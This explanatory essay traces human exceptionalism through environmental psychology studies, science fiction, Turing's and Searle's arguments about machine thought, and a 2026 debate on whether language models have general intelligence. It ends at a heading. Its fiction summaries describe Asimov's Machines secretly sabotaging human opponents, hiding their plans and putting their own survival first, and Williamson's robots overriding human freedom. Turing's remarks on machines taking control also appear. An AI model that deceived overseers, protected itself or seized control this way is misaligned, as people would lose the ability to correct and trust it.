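In 2023 Joan Kim, Betz, Coley and the marine scientist Brian Helmuth argued that human exceptionalism discourages people from protecting the environment. Coley's explanation is that people who do not see themselves as part of a natural system feel less need to preserve it. Helmuth gave Northeastern University the example of a wetland, which absorbs storm surges and removes pollutants from water. When people destroy one, they usually build a seawall to replace part of what it did, which causes erosion that they then have to deal with.

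Betz and Coley had looked for such a link in their second study, with 101 undergraduates, about half of them taking environmental science or a related subject. In late 2018 they asked the students about hurricanes Florence and Michael, which had just struck North Carolina and Florida. Students who agreed more with exceptionalist statements about climate change blamed climate change for less of the damage and felt less close to the victims.

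Betz and Coley found that students who agreed more with such statements had weaker environmental attitudes and habits. Their other measure, how differently a student rated humans and other organisms, was closer to a belief in exemption, but it had no detectable link with attitudes, habits or views about the cause of the damage. This could be because they ignored the direction of the difference and averaged the questions about causing climate change with those about suffering from it. A student who thought that humans were in more danger than other species, or who correctly blamed humans for the warming, could therefore score as highly exceptionalist.

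When Betz and Coley accounted for students' concern about climate change and their views of the hurricanes, exceptionalism no longer predicted attitudes or habits on its own. The data were consistent with exceptionalism making people less likely to blame climate change for storm damage, which then weakens their attitudes and habits. This indirect effect was small. A rise of one standard deviation in exceptionalism went with a fall of 0.09 standard deviations in attitudes and 0.07 in habits.

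Betz and Coley say the influence could run the other way, since blaming climate change for a hurricane may remind people that humans are vulnerable. Some students may also have had scientific reasons for not blaming climate change, because researchers still debate how far they can attribute a particular storm to it.

All the students in the same study also drew concept maps of the causes and effects of climate change, a random half before answering the other questions and the rest afterwards. Nearly every map included human causes, but only half included effects on humans.

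Participants who drew the map first distinguished less between humans and other organisms, though the exercise explained only about 3% of the variation. It had no detectable effect on agreement with exceptionalist statements, concern about climate change, attitudes or habits. Betz and Coley also did not find that it affected answers about causes and effects differently, so it may have weakened the correct belief that humans are mainly to blame as much as the doubtful belief that they are safe.

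For their larger 2025 survey, Kim and Coley recruited 500 people in the United States, about half of them students and the rest online workers. They analysed 287 after excluding people who failed attention checks, gave empty answers or took the survey twice. Each participant read about a forest, a city park or a salt marsh, and said whether they would support new laws and community projects to protect it. Participants also rated statements about human superiority, such as one calling humans the most advanced form of life.

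Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on exceptionalism scored 0.12 standard deviations lower on willingness to protect the place, not counting any effect through their other environmental attitudes. This direct link was no longer statistically significant when Kim and Coley controlled for political conservatism. More conservative people tended to be more exceptionalist and less willing to support protection, so politics may explain part of the link.

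A smaller, indirect link of about 0.04 remained after the adjustment for politics. It involved what Kim and Coley call biocentric attitudes, such as concern for plants and animals. But their measure of these attitudes includes how connected people feel to other living things, and their measure of exceptionalism covers how separate people think humans are from nature. Because these questions are nearly opposite, the answers will be linked even if neither belief causes the other.

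People's views about human influence on nature predicted their support for protecting it about twice as strongly as exceptionalism did. Participants with higher exceptionalism scores also rated human influence on nature slightly lower, so it is doubtful that belief in human superiority helps people recognize that humans in particular are warming the planet.

Some philosophers think a belief in human superiority can lead people to feel responsible for weaker creatures. Kim and her colleagues accepted in 2023 that exceptionalism sometimes brings guilt and a sense of moral duty. Kim and Coley found no support for this idea in 2025. Exceptionalism was associated with weaker environmental attitudes overall, though it may still make some individuals feel responsible.

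Christian tradition holds both that humans have dominion over nature and that they are its stewards. In *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, Saunders, Pomati and Pidgeon (2026) analysed a 2023 survey of 28 countries and found that people who regularly attended religious services generally saw less risk in climate change. The researchers propose that human-centred thinking lowers people's sense of risk when it is selfish or short-sighted, but raises it when people care about harm to other humans.

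Belief in divine protection is another possible cause. Saunders and colleagues cite research on low-lying Pacific islands, where some people have moved to safer land in Australia and many of those who stay trust God to keep them safe. They can trust God in this way without believing that humans are superior to other species or different in kind. Researchers who asked them only how much danger they were in could not tell whether their answers came from faith or from human exceptionalism.

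## Science fiction in which humans must win, and its rivals

Once naturalists had accepted that species die out and others replace them, writers could ask what might replace humans. In 1863, four years after Darwin published his theory of evolution, Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, answered that people were building their own successors. He wrote this in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*.

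### Two attacks on complacency

Butler promised his readers ideas that might "humble our pride". He described machines as a new kingdom of life, following plants and animals. People keep the machines that serve them well and abandon the rest, and Butler thought this shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals. The watch, for instance, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. People were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for humans.

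Butler expected the machines to look after humans much as humans look after horses and dogs, not to kill them, because they would need people to build and repair them. He thought humans would probably be better off. Yet near the end of the piece he called for the destruction of every machine, adding that if this was impossible, people were already slaves. He was partly joking, as when he imagined a "fertile union between two steam engines", and he was mocking the belief that humans will always be the superior species. But his argument requires only that people keep improving useful machines until they cannot do without them, even if the machines are never conscious or hostile.

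H. G. Wells mocked that belief too, along with the belief that humans are exempt from danger. In *The Eve of the War*, the first chapter of his novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Martians study the earth as a man with a microscope might study creatures in a drop of water. Their planet is cooling, and they need a warmer one. Meanwhile, people go about their affairs with "infinite complacency". The narrator says man is so "blinded by his vanity" that no writer before the end of the century had imagined Martians far more intelligent than humans.

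This is historically wrong. The American astronomer Percival Lowell had argued in 1895 that intelligent Martians had built canals across their planet, and in 1897 the German novelist Kurd Lasswitz had written about wiser and better-equipped Martians coming to Earth. Wells's own chapter also includes a reason for doubt other than vanity. His astronomer, Ogilvy, sees flashes on Mars and suggests meteorites or a volcano. He thinks evolution is unlikely to have taken the same direction on two neighbouring planets, and puts the odds against "anything manlike on Mars" at a million to one. The Martians turn out to be huge heads with tentacles, so he is right that they are not manlike, but he overlooks other kinds of intelligent life.

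Wells also reminded his readers that European settlers had waged a war of extermination against the Tasmanians, and asked whether those readers could complain if Martians did the same. In the end, bacteria kill the Martians after human weapons have failed.

### Campbell's preference and the galaxy without aliens

John W. Campbell preferred stories in which humans win by their own efforts. He edited *Astounding Science-Fiction*, the leading American magazine in the field, from the late 1930s until he died in 1971. The novelist Jack Williamson, who wrote for him, says in McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991) that Campbell dominated science fiction until about 1950 in a way no later editor could. According to *The Father of Science Fiction*, an appreciation on the website Tor.com, the magazine's house style was for humans to be usually cleverer and more inventive than aliens,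 even aliens with better technology.

Isaac Asimov, who became one of Campbell's most famous writers, left the fullest account of how this worked. Asimov (1974) recalls in *The Early Asimov or, Eleven Years of Trying Volume 2* that he was nineteen when he began a story called "Homo Sol", and had sold Campbell only one of his previous eighteen stories. In "Homo Sol", humans have just learned interstellar travel, which qualifies them to join a federation of 288 other humanlike species. A federation officer warns that humans learn alarmingly fast. If the federation ignores them for two hundred years, he says, "there won't be a battle; there'll be an annexation". A psychologist solves the problem by sending trade envoys whom humans will trust because they look like the Greek gods Zeus and Demeter.

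The humans are outwitted in the story, but Asimov thought Campbell liked it because they were plainly special. Campbell still asked for two revisions before he accepted it in April 1940, and then added several paragraphs without consulting Asimov.

Asimov suspected that Campbell ranked people on earth in much the same way. To Asimov, Campbell seemed to take it for granted that Americans were superior to other people and that a true American came from north-western European stock. Asimov, who was Jewish, declined to call him racist "in any evil sense". The biographer Alec Nevala-Lee is blunter. In *Astounding* (2018), his history of Campbell and his circle, he writes that Campbell at his worst "expressed views that were unforgivably racist" (quoted in *The Homo Sol Trilogy of Isaac Asimov*). If Asimov was right, what looks like a belief in human superiority was partly a belief that some humans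 were better than others.

To avoid another such dispute, Asimov began writing about a galaxy in which humans are the only intelligent species, which he used for his *Foundation* stories about the fall of a galactic empire. He thought the idea very unlikely, since a large galaxy ought to contain hundreds or thousands of intelligent species. But with no aliens in the story, Campbell could not ask him to make humans better than them. Asimov left the aliens out because he disliked ranking humans above them, though a reader who knew only the stories might take them for an extreme case of anthropocentrism.

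Asimov wrote this account some thirty years later, after Campbell had died and the two men had quarrelled for years over civil rights. Asimov kept a diary, so his dates are more reliable than his reading of Campbell's motives. Campbell also rejected a sequel to "Homo Sol", and Asimov guessed that this was partly because humans never confront aliens in it. But another editor, Frederik Pohl, rejected the sequel too, so it may just have been a weak story.

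Campbell did publish stories that end badly for people. In Asimov's "Nightfall" (1941), the inhabitants of a planet with several suns, who are human in all but name, see the stars for the first time in about two thousand years and go mad, and according to SF Encyclopedia's *Asimov, Isaac*, "the race must start again from scratch". Before he became an editor, Campbell also wrote a story in which machines surpass people, *The Last Evolution* (1932). In it, invaders destroy one human colony after another while machines design better and better successors, ending with a being of pure force. His preference for human victory seems to have been strongest when humans faced a rival species.

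### Robots with safety rules

Asimov used the name "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that an artificial being will turn on its maker, as the creature does in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. He was tired of robot stories with that plot. His own robots were industrial products, and he assumed that engineers would build safeguards into them, as they do with other dangerous tools.

The safeguards were his Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey humans unless this conflicts with the First Law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. Silverberg (2015), in *Robert Silverberg's Reflections*, dates the laws to December 1940 and says that Campbell suggested a general version, which Asimov made explicit. According to the SF Encyclopedia, each man gave the other most of the credit.

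Most of the plots depend on the laws working badly. In "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury casually tell a robot to fetch selenium from a pool that turns out to be dangerous. Because the robot was expensive, its makers gave it an unusually strong drive to protect itself. The order pulls it towards the pool and the danger pushes it back, so it runs in circles at the distance where the two balance. One of the men finally walks into danger, and the robot comes to save him because the First Law outweighs both other drives.

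"Little Lost Robot" (1947) is more alarming. Ordinary robots at a research station keep dragging people away from mild radiation, so the manufacturer supplies a few without the clause about inaction. One of the altered robots hides among 62 ordinary ones that look exactly like it. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, wants all 63 destroyed. She explains that the altered robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Her colleague Peter Bogert says she has a Frankenstein complex. She turns out to be right, and the robot attacks her. Bogert had dismissed her objection by attributing a motive to her, as Freud did with his critics.

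Elsewhere Asimov was more sympathetic to the idea that distrust of robots is a prejudice. In the passages that link the stories of *I, Robot* (1950), Calvin tells a young reporter that he shares "a prejudice against robots which is quite unreasoning". In "Evidence", the politician Stephen Byerley runs for mayor while opponents accuse him of being a robot. He wins after punching a heckler in front of a crowd, which convinces voters he is human because a robot could not hit a human. Calvin privately suspects that the heckler was a robot too. She would be glad to have a robot in office, because it would be incapable of tyranny or corruption.

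Whether she is right depends on the First Law, which a manufacturer might not want to install. Silverberg contrasts Asimov's laws with Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953), in which Americans fight the Russians with small robots called claws. In the passage Silverberg quotes, a claw climbs a soldier and cuts his throat, as its makers designed it to do.

### Machines that quietly govern

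In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, Byerley has become head of the world government. The year is 2052, and four giant computers, called the Machines, plan the economies of the world's four regions. War, unemployment and famine have ended. The Machines are not supposed to make even small errors, but a steel company has produced too much steel, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is producing too little.

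Nobody can check the Machines, because engineers used one artificial brain to help design a more complicated one and repeated the process ten times, until no human could follow the result. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain the mistake about steel, it replies that "the matter admits of no explanation."

Byerley visits the officials in charge of the four regions, and none of them is worried. One calls the Machine "just a laborsaving device" that people could do without. Another, who calls it "only a tool", points out that the Machine cannot replace the buyers who grade cotton by touch, because they cannot explain how they do it. He is also sure that people will always be needed to find new data and think of new questions.

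Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful businessmen and engineers who resent taking orders from the Machines. He thinks they are deliberately ignoring the Machines' instructions so that people will lose faith in them, and he plans to ban the group. Calvin tells him that this is a mistake, and reasons as follows:

- When an executive disobeys a Machine, it learns how he tends to disobey. It can then adjust its advice so that his disobedience produces the right result, so the Society cannot be causing the errors.
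- The Machines serve everyone, so for them the First Law forbids harm to humanity as a whole.
- Losing the Machines would do humanity great economic harm, so they must protect themselves first.
- They are therefore causing small failures on purpose, to remove members of the Society from positions where they could do damage.

Two cases fit the pattern. A member who ran an iodine plant lost it to a more efficient competitor after the Machine failed to warn him to modernize. The engineer in charge of the canal resigned when his calculations proved wrong, insisting that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time. Calvin says the Machines hurt people no more than they need to and keep their plans secret because the truth might hurt human pride. Byerley calls this horrible, and Calvin replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!"

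Calvin admits that she is guessing. A Machine that wanted power for some other purpose would also get rid of its opponents and refuse to explain, so nothing Byerley has seen can show that the Machines mean well. She relies on the First Law, but nobody can inspect a Machine to see whether the law has survived ten rounds of redesign. Readers can trust the law because Asimov made it a rule of his fictional world.

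The characters' pride affects them in different ways. The official who is confident that machines will always need human minds doesn't notice that humans have lost control, but the members of the Society, who complain that the Machine robs man of his soul, do. Byerley objects that Calvin has just told him the Society is right.

Asimov worried about what dependence on machines would do to people. Inaba, a professor at Meiji Gakuin University in Tokyo, points out that in Asimov's early robot stories, humans who settle other planets with robots grow weak from being served. But central control still appealed to Asimov. According to *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (2025), his late novels lead up to a single consciousness spanning the galaxy, which his characters accept as the natural goal of human history.

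### Protection without limits

Three years before "The Evitable Conflict", Campbell had published a much darker story about helpful machines, Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947). Underhill, who sells simple household robots in a small town, finds a new competitor offering far better ones for free. These robots, called humanoids, exist to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They soon take over the police, the banks and Underhill's home. According to the Kirkus review of *The Humanoids*, "anything dangerous, exciting, or new in human existence is utterly forbidden". The humanoids operate on the brain of anyone who remains unhappy. Their inventor tries to destroy them and fails, and after his operation he is content. Underhill sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

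The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* argues that Williamson looked at Asimov's kind of robot from a different angle rather than returning to the old hostile kind. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and a robot that took this literally would have grounds to stop people from driving, drinking or climbing a ladder. Williamson's humanoids work exactly as their inventor intended. His mistake was in what he chose to make them do, so repairing them would not help.

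Williamson told McCaffery that he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made him think about well-meant inventions with disastrous results. He had also abandoned a story about an astronaut whose robot companion could survive heat, radiation and strong gravity. Looking at it again, he was struck by "how inferior humanity is in many ways to mechanical creations". He later traced the finished story's emotional force to his childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother, afraid of scorpions and mountain lions, kept him too long in his crib.

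Williamson had not consulted Campbell about the story, but Campbell liked it and bought it even though the humans lose completely. Campbell did influence the sequel, *The Humanoids*. He was interested in experiments on psychic powers at Duke University, and he suggested that people use such powers to defeat the robots. Williamson had first planned for the humanoids to learn the powers themselves and brainwash people into thinking they were happy. Campbell's suggestion fits Asimov's description of him as an editor who wanted humans to have some special quality that brought them victory. It could also reflect his fascination with psychic research and his wish to see it in print.

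Williamson himself did not think humans were special, and told McCaffery that human life was "pretty much irrelevant in the cosmos". But he was not an alarmist, and thought people had become too pessimistic about technology.

### Minds without a human standard

The humanoids and Asimov's Machines are superhuman but still devoted to people, which may make them easier for readers to follow. Strange Horizons quotes the writer Lester del Rey's summary of Campbell's 1938 advice to authors, which was that even when a character is a robot, "human readers need human reactions from him". Other writers have tried to do without human reactions. SF Encyclopedia's *Aliens* lists, as one possibility, minds so different from ours that they can't be compared.

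In *Solaris* (1961), by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, a living ocean covers the planet Solaris, which circles two suns and ought to have an unstable orbit. The ocean somehow corrects the orbit. Some scientists take this as proof of intelligence, while others see a mindless biological process. Researchers spend generations naming and classifying the enormous shapes that rise from the surface, but never manage to communicate with the ocean.

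After researchers on a station above the planet bombard the ocean with X-rays, living copies of people from their memories begin to appear on board. The psychologist Kris Kelvin wakes to find a copy of his wife, who killed herself years before. Nobody can tell whether the ocean intends the copies as a gift, a punishment or an experiment, or intends anything at all. One of Kelvin's colleagues says that humans do not want other worlds, only mirrors. People who deny that the ocean thinks may be judging it by the standard of the human mind, and so may people who want it to greet them. The second group's mistake is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human thoughts or feelings to something that may lack them.

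In *Golem XIV*, which Lem published in full in 1981, the alien mind is a machine. The American military builds a series of ever more powerful computers to plan its strategy, but Golem XIV loses interest in war and lectures to scientists instead. It tells them that evolution did not aim at humans, and that living things are only a means by which the genetic code passes itself on. It can talk like a person when it wants to be understood, but it warns its listeners not to mistake it for one. A still more advanced computer, Honest Annie, doesn't talk to people at all, and eventually Golem also falls silent. Unlike Asimov's Machines, which hide their plans to spare human feelings, Lem's computers are silent because other things interest them more.

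Terry Bisson's "They're Made Out of Meat" (1991), a very short story told entirely in dialogue, reverses the usual doubt about whether machines can think. Two beings exploring the galaxy discuss a newly found species, evidently ours. One reports that its members are meat all the way through. The other cannot believe it, and suggests that the radio signals they have picked up must come from machines. The first explains that the meat built the machines. The second then proposes that the creatures are meat for only part of their lives, or have a brain that isn't meat. The first replies that the brain is meat too, and that it does the thinking.

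The sceptic has some reason to doubt, because it knows of many intelligent species and none of them thinks with meat. It asks for more evidence and tries out other explanations, and the evidence eventually convinces it. But the two explorers still find meat distasteful and do not want to deal with it, so they decide to erase the records and mark the region as uninhabited, although their rules require them to welcome every intelligent species.

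Bisson's joke shows why it is a weak argument to say that a material cannot think because the idea sounds absurd: the same argument would mean that humans cannot think. The joke is not evidence that computers can think, and there may be better reasons to doubt that they can.

### What stories can show

By 1950 a reader of popular fiction could have come across machines that replace humanity, machines that nobody can check and machines that do harm by following their instructions. People who later dismissed such dangers were dismissing ideas that writers had already explored. But a person can enjoy a story about a catastrophe without believing that it could happen, so they may still have failed to imagine these dangers as real.

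A published story also doesn't show what its readers believed, and it doesn't always show what its author believed. Campbell's taste affected what Asimov wrote, and Asimov needed the money. Readers may also interpret the same book differently. Williamson recalled about fifty newspaper reviews of *The Humanoids*, and told McCaffery that no two reviewers had understood the ending the same way.

Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar who is very critical of speculation about AI, argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that AI in science fiction often falls into clichés that expose human exceptionalism. He also says that such stories cannot provide valid forecasts, because their authors write them as popular drama. Williamson, who had been selling science fiction since 1928, was proud of the predictions the genre had got right, but he admitted that a writer may choose the least probable event "simply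 because you want the unexpected".

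## Objections to thinking machines, from Turing's list to the dispute of 2026

Alan Turing began *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, with five reasons why people refused to believe that machines could be intelligent. Some did not want to admit that humans could have rivals in intellectual power, and Turing thought intellectuals were as unwilling as anyone because they had more to lose. Others felt that building such machines would be "Promethean irreverence". Turing called these two reasons purely emotional and did not think they needed refuting. He argued against the other three, which were that machines had so far done only simple jobs, that mathematicians had proved limits on what machines can do, and that any intelligence in a machine would only reflect its maker's.

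The report was not published in Turing's lifetime. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, he knew he was contradicting common assumptions about the uniqueness of human abilities, and happily called himself a heretic.

Turing (1950) answered a longer list of nine objections in a philosophy journal. He first replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test, the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

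### Objections that seem to set humans apart

The theological objection was that only an immortal soul can think, and that God has given one to every man and woman but to no animal or machine. On this view humans differ in kind from both, so no machine can think. Turing accepted none of it but replied in religious terms. He argued that an almighty God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably after improving its brain, and that the same reasoning applied to machines. He added that building a thinking machine would be no more irreverent than having a child.

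Another objection, which Turing called "heads in the sand", is that it would be dreadful if machines could think, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. He admitted that people seldom put it so openly, but thought the feeling affected most of those who considered the subject. "We like to believe that Man is in some subtle way superior", he wrote, and if humans are necessarily superior, they cannot lose their commanding position. He thought this explained why the theological objection was popular. He also expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, who value the power of thinking more than others do. He offered consolation instead of a refutation, and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

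Turing gave no evidence for this diagnosis, and it covers two worries. People may dread thinking machines because they would make humans less special, which is an identity threat, or because they might take over, which is a realistic threat. Someone with the second worry has noticed the danger before deciding not to believe in it.

The argument from consciousness came from Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where Turing worked. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". He also said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused.

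Turing replied that on the most extreme version of Jefferson's view, nobody could know that anyone else thinks, because nobody can feel another person's thoughts. In practice people politely assume that everyone thinks. He imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends its own sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. It rejects "a winter's day" because nobody wants to be compared to one. Examiners ask such questions to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and Turing expected Jefferson to accept the same evidence from a machine. But Jefferson still disagreed with him when they appeared together on BBC radio in January 1952.

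Jefferson's demand for feeling does not set humans apart from other animals, since a dog can be pleased or miserable. His demand for a sonnet excludes other animals, but it would also exclude most humans. In the same lecture he objected to the consequences of comparing minds with machines, warning that it encouraged harmful political dogmas and weakened religious beliefs that supported good conduct.

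People also told Turing that no machine would ever be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream or do something really new. Turing thought such claims were often the argument from consciousness in disguise, but he attributed most of them to people's experience of machines. People had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly and useless outside one narrow purpose, and had concluded that machines must be like that. He compared this with English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. A person can make this mistake about machines without having any opinion about humans, even though the claims look like attempts to keep something for humans.

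### Objections about mathematics, novelty and brains

The mathematical objection starts from theorems. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any sufficiently powerful logical system, if it is consistent, contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing had proved a similar result about machines. Suppose we ask a machine, M, whether a second machine, D, will ever answer "yes" to any question. An engineer can design D to find out what M says about this and then do the opposite:

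- If M says that D will answer "yes", D never does, so M is wrong.
- If M says that D never will, D answers "yes", so M is wrong.
- If M says nothing, it has failed to answer.

Some critics concluded that machines have a limitation that the human mind does not. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human mind is free of it. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who shows one machine to be wrong has not beaten all machines, because another may be cleverer.

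These critics conclude that humans rank above machines rather than assuming it, so showing them a flaw in their reasoning could change their minds. Turing expected most of them to accept the imitation game as a basis for discussion, but he thought that people who relied on theology or dread would probably not be interested in any criteria. Asking people what evidence they would accept is a better way to tell these groups apart than guessing at their feelings.

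In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing thought the evidence she had gave her no reason to believe otherwise. But machines often surprised him, because people do not see every consequence of a fact the moment they learn it. He also proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, and wrote that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

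Other critics pointed out that nerve cells respond by degrees, whereas a digital computer moves between separate states. This objection applies to a dog's brain as much as a human's. Turing answered that an interrogator could not exploit the difference. If a computer had to imitate a continuous machine's estimate of pi, for instance, it could choose at random among values near 3.14.

Some argued that people cannot be machines because no set of rules tells a person what to do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. Turing agreed that there were no such rules, but said that people might still obey laws of nature that nobody had found. To show how hard such laws could be to find, he described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict its next reply from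 the earlier ones.

The ninth objection on Turing's list was extrasensory perception. Turing thought it "quite a strong one" and called the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming". He worried that a telepathic human would guess playing cards better than a machine could, so he suggested a "telepathy-proof room". The evidence for telepathy has not held up, which makes this one of the weakest objections.

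### Turing on machines taking control

Turing said more about danger in two talks in 1951. In a BBC broadcast that May, he warned that a thinking machine might be cleverer than people, and asked where that would leave them. Even if people could keep control by switching off the power at the right moments, he thought the species should feel humbled. He said pigs or rats could in theory overtake us too, but nobody worries about that because they have lived beside us for so long without becoming much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and would probably arrive within a thousand years if it arrived at all.

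In the other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he pointed out that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He thought they would soon surpass humans and would therefore take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the novel in which Samuel Butler developed his 1863 letter about machines. Turing again predicted resistance from intellectuals, but this time from fear of losing their jobs. Job loss is a realistic threat, and fear of it could lead to the same denials as wounded pride.

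Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called it "comic-strip stuff" in 2004. Others think Turing was making a serious point in a joking tone. Either way, he treated the humbling of humans and their loss of control as separate possibilities, and someone could fear one without the other.

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Even if fear or vanity leads people to deny that machines can think, those people may still be right. Rejecting their claim because of where it came from would be the genetic fallacy. Turing worried that people would use the same fallacy against him. Early in 1952, while facing prosecution for having sex with a man, he wrote to a friend that some might adopt this syllogism: "Turing believes machines think. Turing lies with men. Therefore machines do not think."

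Freud came close to this when he attributed doubts about psychoanalysis to injured self-love. Turing mostly avoided it. He diagnosed the fear but also answered the other objections one by one, including the theological objection, which he thought was popular because of that fear.

A person's motive matters when they ask to be believed without giving reasons. If a professor of literature announces that no machine will ever write a good poem, and we learn that she dreads the idea, we should give her opinion less weight. If she offers an argument, we can check it, and her dread has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

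Turing had motives too. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Copeland's introduction to the 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, said that Turing intended it less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda". Turing wanted philosophers and scientists to take intelligent machines seriously. That motive is no reason to think his replies to the objections are wrong.

### Searle's Chinese room

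In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a closed room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, so he can't tell that the strings of symbols people pass him from outside are questions. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the symbols it prescribes and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside believe they are writing to a native speaker.

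Searle still doesn't understand a word. Yet he has done everything that a computer does when it runs a program, so he concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. His argument has three premises:

- Programs work only with the form of symbols, or syntax.
- Minds have thoughts that mean something, which philosophers call semantics.
- Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.

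If all three premises are true, a program by itself is not enough for a mind. The story of the room supports the last one, which most critics attack.

Some critics say that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese even though he does not, much as a brain can understand English though no single nerve cell does. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. The critics can reply that he would then be running a second mind without sharing its thoughts. Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with cameras to connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle said the cameras would just send him more symbols.

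The argument's strength depends largely on how far we can trust the feeling that nothing in the room understands. A rulebook that could handle any conversation would be enormous, and a man might need years to produce one reply, so it's hard to picture what the whole system would be like. Such a feeling can be wrong, as it is for the aliens in Terry Bisson's story, who are just as sure that meat cannot think.

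Searle's argument does not depend on a belief that humans are unique. He thought that brains are biological machines and that many animals have minds. He also allowed that people might one day build a thinking machine, though it would need the same causal powers as a brain, not just the right program. The argument is also no reason to think machines are safe. If someone asked the room for a plan to disable a power station, the plan would work equally well whether or not anything in the room understood it.

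### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by four academics at the University of California San Diego: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already have general intelligence. Others had said so before. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared such models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

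Chen and colleagues mean by general intelligence enough breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth within each. They do not require a system to be perfect, to master every field or to work like a human brain, because no individual human is perfect or masters everything. In the University of California's account of their argument, Johnson describes three levels of evidence:

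- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels. They do not think general intelligence requires the third, because few humans reach it. On conversation, Johnson cites a 2025 study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Turing had predicted only that a machine would fool interrogators about 30% of the time.

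Belkin told the university that the subject is emotionally charged because "it challenges human exceptionalism and our standing as being uniquely intelligent". He then repeated Freud's story of humanity's demotions, replacing psychoanalysis with AI. His account of Copernicus is as historically weak as Freud's. Johnson also recalls Turing's "heads in the sand" objection, but she describes a fear of social upheaval, which people can have without thinking that humans are special.

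The four academics also attribute some of the disagreement to how people define general intelligence. Industry leaders often define it by what would be profitable, such as perfect reliability or instant learning. Someone who uses that standard may deny that general intelligence has arrived even if they don't feel threatened.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a page on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarizes the article, and philosophers commenting there quote several of its replies to objections. Many of the objections resemble ones Turing dealt with.

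| Objection in 2026 | Reply by Chen and colleagues | Turing in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech | Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could learn because she and her teacher could communicate |
| Models have no goals of their own | An oracle that speaks only when asked can still be intelligent | Critics said that machines would never "have initiative" |
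| Models state falsehoods with confidence | People have false memories and biases | Critics said that machines could not make mistakes, and he replied that they could |
| Models need far more examples than children do | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year | He assumed that a machine would take about as much teaching as a child |

Critics now complain that machines make mistakes, whereas Turing's critics expected a machine to be exposed by its perfect arithmetic, and he suggested that it could make errors on purpose. On learning, Turing's estimate was far too low. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher who commented on Daily Nous, thinks the difference between a baby and an LLM is too large to be one of speed, because a baby recognizes patterns and an LLM relies on the sheer amount of data. The comparison with the chess master doesn't answer her objection,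 because it assumes that the slow learner and the fast one end up with the same ability.

Some critics call LLMs "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine what people have written without understanding it. The criticism combines Turing's worry about learning "parrot fashion" with Lovelace's doubt that a machine could originate anything. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the legal philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports, one contributor saw no evidence that language models could produce original proofs and no reason to expect any. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. These proofs refute the prediction, but a follower of Searle would still say that the systems do not understand them.

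### Whether the doubts are a bias

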